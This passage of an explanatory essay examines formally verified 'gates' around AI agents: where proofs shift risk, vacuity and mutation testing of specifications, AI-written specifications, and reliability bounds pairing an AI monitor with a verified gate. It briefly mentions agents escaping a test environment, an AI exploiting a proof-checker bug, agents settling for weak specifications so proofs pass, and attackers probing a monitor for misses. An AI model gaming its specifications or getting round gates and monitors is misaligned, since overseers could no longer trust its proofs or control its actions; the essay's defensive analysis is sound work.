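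The gate, for example, has infinitely many possible runs, but checking five rows proves that no run ends with an action taking effect while the gate is Closed. Adding a row that runs an arbitrary program, and closes the gate only if that program finishes, could make the gate's behaviour as hard to predict as any program's, but a designer can avoid this by leaving that row out.

The designer gives up some freedom in return. Any consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some safe programs without a safety proof, so a designer may have to replace a safe design with one that is easier to prove safe. A gatekeeper that requires proofs will also reject some harmless programs, as the eBPF verifier does when it checks small programs before an operating-system kernel runs them. Pérez-Acle shows that this is acceptable when the gatekeeper has a checkable list that includes every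 program it must admit and no forbidden one. Such a list is easy to write if users need only a few simple types of program.

This reply works better for gates than for the agents behind them. A person can choose every row of a gate's table, but developers train a language model rather than choosing its rules one by one. They can put a provable gate around an agent that nobody can verify, but the gate protects only against outcomes it can recognise and block.

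### Where a proof moves the risk

Suppose a designer has proved that a system is safe. Kang and Kim identify four things that must still be true before anyone can rely on the proof, and describe the risk as having moved to those four places:

| Where the risk moves | What has to be true | How it could go wrong for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets an AI system pass off a false theorem about the gate |
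| The mathematical theory | It is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite | The theory also proves that the gate is unsafe |
| The definitions | "Violation" covers what the operator wants to prevent | Permitted payments add up to a loss that nobody defined as a violation |
| The match between model and system | The real system can do nothing that the model cannot | A log server outside the gate can also send messages to the internet |

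AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, so relying on the checker carries a real risk, although using a second, independent checker reduces it.

The mathematical theory is probably the safest of the four. Kang and Kim show that a safety theorem is true if the theory that proves it is consistent. Suppose a theory proved that the gate is safe when it is not. Some finite run would then contain a violation. The theory could also prove that this violation occurs, by calculating the run step by step, so it would contradict itself. Mathematicians have studied the consistency of the standard theories for about a century, and every proof in a theory relies on the same assumption. Without a proof, we would have to assume separately that each new program is safe.

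A liveness theorem requires a stronger assumption than consistency, namely that what the theory proves about infinite runs is true. If a consistent theory wrongly proved that every stop leads to Closed, the counterexample would be a run that never ends, and no finite calculation would expose it. Few people doubt the stronger assumption for the theories that proof assistants use.

No further proof can settle whether the definitions are right or whether the model matches the real system. People have to judge whether the specification expresses what the operator wants and compare the model with the machine. They can reuse good definitions in many projects, but they have to repeat the comparison for every system they deploy. In July 2026, a valid proof about the test environment would not have stopped the agents from getting out if its model had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages.

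## How can a claim of formal verification be checked?

People can test specifications, much as programmers test code. Many of these tests change the specification or the system slightly and run the proof again. If the proof succeeds when it should have failed, the theorem rules out less than intended.

### Vacuity detection

Suppose the gate's designer leaves the Stop row out of the table by mistake. The model then never enters Stopping, so the liveness claim □(Stopping ⇒ ◇Closed) is vacuously true and a model checker accepts it. Beer and colleagues were the first to treat this problem formally. *Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, reports their statement that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The figure comes from the team's own experience of early runs, so it does not estimate how many finished proofs are vacuous.

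In Beer and colleagues' definition, a part of a specification does not affect the result if the model satisfies the specification whatever one puts in that part's place. A specification passes vacuously if it has such a part. For a part that occurs only once, a tool needs to try just one replacement, the one that makes the specification hardest to satisfy. That is "false" for a promised outcome and "true" for the condition that triggers the promise. For the gate, this gives three tests:

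| Claim | Replacement | Harder version | A gate that satisfies the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stop leads to Closed | "Closed" becomes false | The gate is never in Stopping | one with no stop command |
| Every stop leads to Closed | "Stopping" becomes true | The gate always closes in the end | one that shuts by itself, whether or not anyone presses stop |
| No action takes effect while the gate is Closed | "Closed" becomes true | No action ever takes effect | one that refuses everything |

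The original gate satisfies none of the harder versions, so neither claim is vacuous for it.

A test that takes less work is to replace the whole conclusion with "false" and try the proof again. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the manual for a tool that verifies smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), describes an option that does this for each rule the tool has proved. If the second proof succeeds, the situation the rule describes never arises, so the first proof is meaningless.

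Some vacuous passes are harmless. Beer and colleagues wrote that the ones they found always pointed to a real problem, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which users did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, if a customer has switched off the gate's maintenance mode, every rule about maintenance passes vacuously even though nothing is wrong.

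### Changing the system

Vacuity detection checks only the requirements in the specification, so it cannot find a missing one. Ball and Kupferman describe a complementary test for missing requirements, called coverage, which changes the system but not the specification. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover the part that changed.

Two changes to the gate's table show the difference. If the designer lets Close happen while actions are still in progress, the safety proof fails, as it should. If the designer instead deletes the condition that the gate's rules must permit an action before Admit can happen, the gate admits every action while it is Open, including payments that the company has forbidden. The safety and liveness proofs still succeed, because neither property mentions the rules. The designer needs to add a property stating that the gate admits an action only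 if its rules permit it.

Ball and Kupferman point out that the same person often writes the design and the specification, so a behaviour missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too. This is a good reason to let a program choose the changes.

### What IronSpec found

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mutates the specification and leaves the program unchanged. Its simplest example is a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and so does one that turns 1, 6, 7, 2 into 1, 42, 100. To exclude such programs, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

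IronSpec looks for such gaps in programs that already have a proof:

1. It makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than".
2. It discards the new version if it is no stricter than the original, because the program is then certain to satisfy it.
3. It discards the new version if the change has made it vacuous.
4. It runs the whole proof against each remaining version.

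If the proof succeeds, the program does something that the original specification did not require. A person then decides whether that difference matters. IronSpec also includes a quick check for outputs that no requirement restricts, and a method for writing small proofs about single examples. One such proof could test whether the sorting specification rejects 42, 500 as the sorted form of 42, 1, 500.

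Goldweber and colleagues applied these tools to six real systems with proofs and found ten specification bugs, at least one in each system. A program that returned a single zero byte for any message would have met the specification of an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. A server that always reported an error would have met the specification for two operations of a file server called daisy-nfsd, which is the same fault as a gate that refuses everything. In at least half of the ten cases, the existing program appeared correct, but a later change could break it without making the proof fail.

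The most important case for adversarial resistance theorems is QBFT, a protocol that blockchain servers use to reach agreement even if some of them are hostile. Its model let a hostile server copy honest servers' signed approvals from only some kinds of message, although a real one could copy them from any message it received. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run that broke the safety property.

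That run also depended on a second mistake, which made the attacker too strong by letting it invent honest servers' approvals. The two errors had hidden each other. Because the attacker was unrealistically strong, the failed proof does not show that QBFT is insecure. The original proof still had not established its security against a realistic attacker. A designer has to test the definition of the attacker as well as the property.

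Across all the experiments by Goldweber and colleagues, 61 changed specifications survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Eleven of the 13 concerned the attacker in QBFT. Some of these showed that the proof would still succeed with no attackers, which is true of any safety proof that covers attackers. They were still useful because they prompted the researchers to ask whether the modelled attacker was too weak.

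This check takes much less effort than writing a proof. Researchers who were not experts on daisy-nfsd found its bug in one to two hours. But the method relies on a difference between the program and its specification. If both contain the same mistake, there may be no surviving changed version to reveal it.

### When AI systems write the specification too

These tests matter more now that proofs are easy to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), language models produced a program and its proof from a given specification for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those rates are now out of date, and they don't allow a fair comparison of the three languages because the tasks differed. In *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models were given the same 77 classical algorithms with the same requirements in each language, and Gemini-3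 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny. By late 2026, the two best models solved every task in Strelbytska and colleagues' tests.

AI systems now often write the specification as well as the program and the proof. Moon and Varshney used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each run that produced specifications and proofs for their agent framework, and one of the resulting rules restricted nothing.

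An AI agent told to get a proof accepted may settle for a weak specification because it is easier to prove. A person who spends months on a proof by hand has many chances to notice a missing requirement. When an agent finishes the proof overnight, people may not look closely at the specification until something goes wrong.

AI-written specifications appear to need this scrutiny. In *VERINA*, by Ye and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's o3, an older model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 52.3%. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak. Some published success rates therefore include proofs of weaker properties than intended.

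That second finding came from property-based testing, which generates many random examples and checks whether a stated property holds for each. For instance, a program can test a sorting specification by generating thousands of wrong answers and checking whether the specification accepts any. This can expose a weak specification without anyone attempting a proof.

Random tests can also compare a specification with a running system. Kim (2026), in a keynote talk on validating AI-written code, recommends checking each proposed property with a prover, to find out whether it is correct, and with tests, to find out whether the real system has it. If a property has a proof but fails a test, the model and the system must differ somewhere. Galois' *FVSpec* draws on 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects, which AI systems translate into Lean specifications. The requirements therefore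 come from the software's developers rather than from an AI system's reading of the finished code, although the translation can introduce errors.

FVSpec received funding from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. When ARIA set out its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, it hoped to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis published in May 2026, programme director Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

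ARIA moved £18 million that it had set aside for training AI models into tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software faster than anyone can verify it. As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to place most of their trust in specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds work on these problems:

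- helping people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification;
- checking, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the mathematical model;
- giving an outsider good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not some other one.

A customer faces the third problem when a vendor hands over a proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and these are goals rather than finished tools.

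### Questioning one claim

Suppose a company sells the original gate with the sentence "Our stop mechanism is formally verified against all known failure modes." A customer asks for the files behind it and puts seven questions to them. The company and its answers are invented:

| Question | What the files show |
|---|---|
| Which properties? | No action takes effect after the gate closes, and every stop leads to closure |
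| Which attacker? | An agent that can send any action at any time, but cannot alter the gate, go round it, or block the operator's command |
| Which fairness and timing assumptions? | Every admitted action finishes, and the gate keeps running; there is no deadline |
| Which code? | None; the proofs are about the table, and 50,000 random tests found no difference between the table and the program |
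| Which checker and axioms? | Lean accepted the first property for any number of actions, using only its standard axioms; TLC checked the second for up to three actions |
| Who wrote the list of failures? | Four of the company's own engineers, in March 2026 |
| What does the company monitor in operation? | Whether each stop closes the gate within ten seconds, and whether the bank's records match the gate's log |

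The axioms are quick to check. Lean lets an author mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and carry on, but its report of the axioms behind a theorem shows whether any such gap remains.

"All known failure modes" refers to the ten failures on the engineers' list, which were those known to four people in March. The proofs cover seven of them, including a new action that arrives after the stop. They don't cover a power cut, a stolen operator's key or a forgotten route to the internet, because the table can't represent them.

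David and colleagues offer a good pattern for a more careful claim. They put a label on every statement that Lean has checked, and sort threats into those they prove impossible, those they only make harder, and those outside their scope. A harmful database command hidden inside a permitted web request belongs to the second group, because their checks on content may catch it but an attacker can get round them. The gate's vendor could write:

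> In our model of the gate, no action takes effect after the gate has closed, whatever the agent sends. Lean has checked a proof of this for any number of actions. With at most three actions in progress, every stop command that reaches the gate leads to closure, provided that each admitted action finishes and the gate keeps running. We have not proved a time limit. Both results assume that every action passes through the gate and that the agent cannot alter it. We have tested, but not proved, that our program matches the model. The proofs do not cover power cuts, stolen keys or routes around the gate. In operation, we raise an alarm if a stop takes longer than ten seconds, and we compare the gate's log with the bank's records every day.

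This longer version is less impressive, but it shows the customer that a hostile agent could prevent closure by starting an action that never finishes, which the original sentence left out. The customer can then ask for a mechanism that cancels unfinished actions, and for a proof that doesn't assume they finish.

### Putting a number on the doubt that remains

Even a careful claim leaves some doubt about the specification, the code and the assumptions. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to include such doubt in a calculation. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The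 backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

A company could protect its payments in a similar way. Channel A is an AI monitor that examines each payment and misses one forbidden payment in 1,000 in tests. Channel B is a small verified gate that permits payments only to approved accounts. Either channel can block a payment on its own.

If both channels were merely well tested, multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 1% of forbidden payments are hard to recognise, and each channel independently misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each channel then misses one forbidden payment in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives one in a million for both channels missing the same payment, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

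Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about channel B: how likely is it to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail? Their argument has four steps:

1. A forbidden payment gets through only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so a failure of both requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
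4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It does not depend on which payment arrives, so it does not change the chance that A fails on this one.

Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

This number averages a 99% chance that no forbidden payment ever gets through and a 1% chance that up to one in 1,000 does, so it is not an ordinary failure rate. Over 100,000 attempts, the average is at most one failure, but the company will probably see none or, if B is imperfect, as many as about 100.

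The bound depends on several conditions:

- **The channels share almost nothing.** If both get the account number from the same faulty program, one fault can defeat both.
- **The tests of A match real use.** Each kind of demand must be as common in the tests as in operation, and the testers must be able to tell whether A responded correctly. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴.
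- **"Perfect" means free of dangerous failures.** A valid proof is good evidence for this, but B can satisfy a wrong specification and still fail.
- **Doubts about A and B are separate.** Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the task. If they did, A's failure rate is 2 × 10⁻³ and B's chance of imperfection is 2 × 10⁻²; if they did not, both are zero. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the simple answer.

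To allow for shared faults and shared doubts, Littlewood and Rushby add a term, which they suggest setting at 10⁻⁵. This raises the payment system's bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A much better proof that cut B's chance of imperfection to 10⁻⁴ would lower the bound only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because the added term would account for nearly all of it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are seldom independent.

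The calculation also covers only failures to block. Since either channel can block a payment, the pair will usually block more legitimate payments than either would alone.

Channel A's failure rate of one in 1,000 applies to payments as they normally arrive, but an attacker can choose which payments to send. With a private copy of the monitor, an attacker who tried 5,000 random forbidden payments would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that it misses, and could then send similar ones repeatedly. Against that attacker, A's failure probability could be close to 1, so the bound rises a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻².

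The figure for channel B still holds when the attacker searches for failing inputs, because a perfect channel has none. But the whole bound now depends on that figure, and "perfect" has to cover everything this attacker can do, including looking for a way round the gate. Littlewood and Rushby treat the figure as an expert's degree of belief, informed by proofs, tests and analysis. Goldweber and colleagues found specification bugs in all six of the verified systems they examined. Many of the programs themselves appeared correct, but an assessor who assigns a new gate a 1% chance of imperfection should still be able to explain why its specification is so much more trustworthy than the specifications of those six systems.
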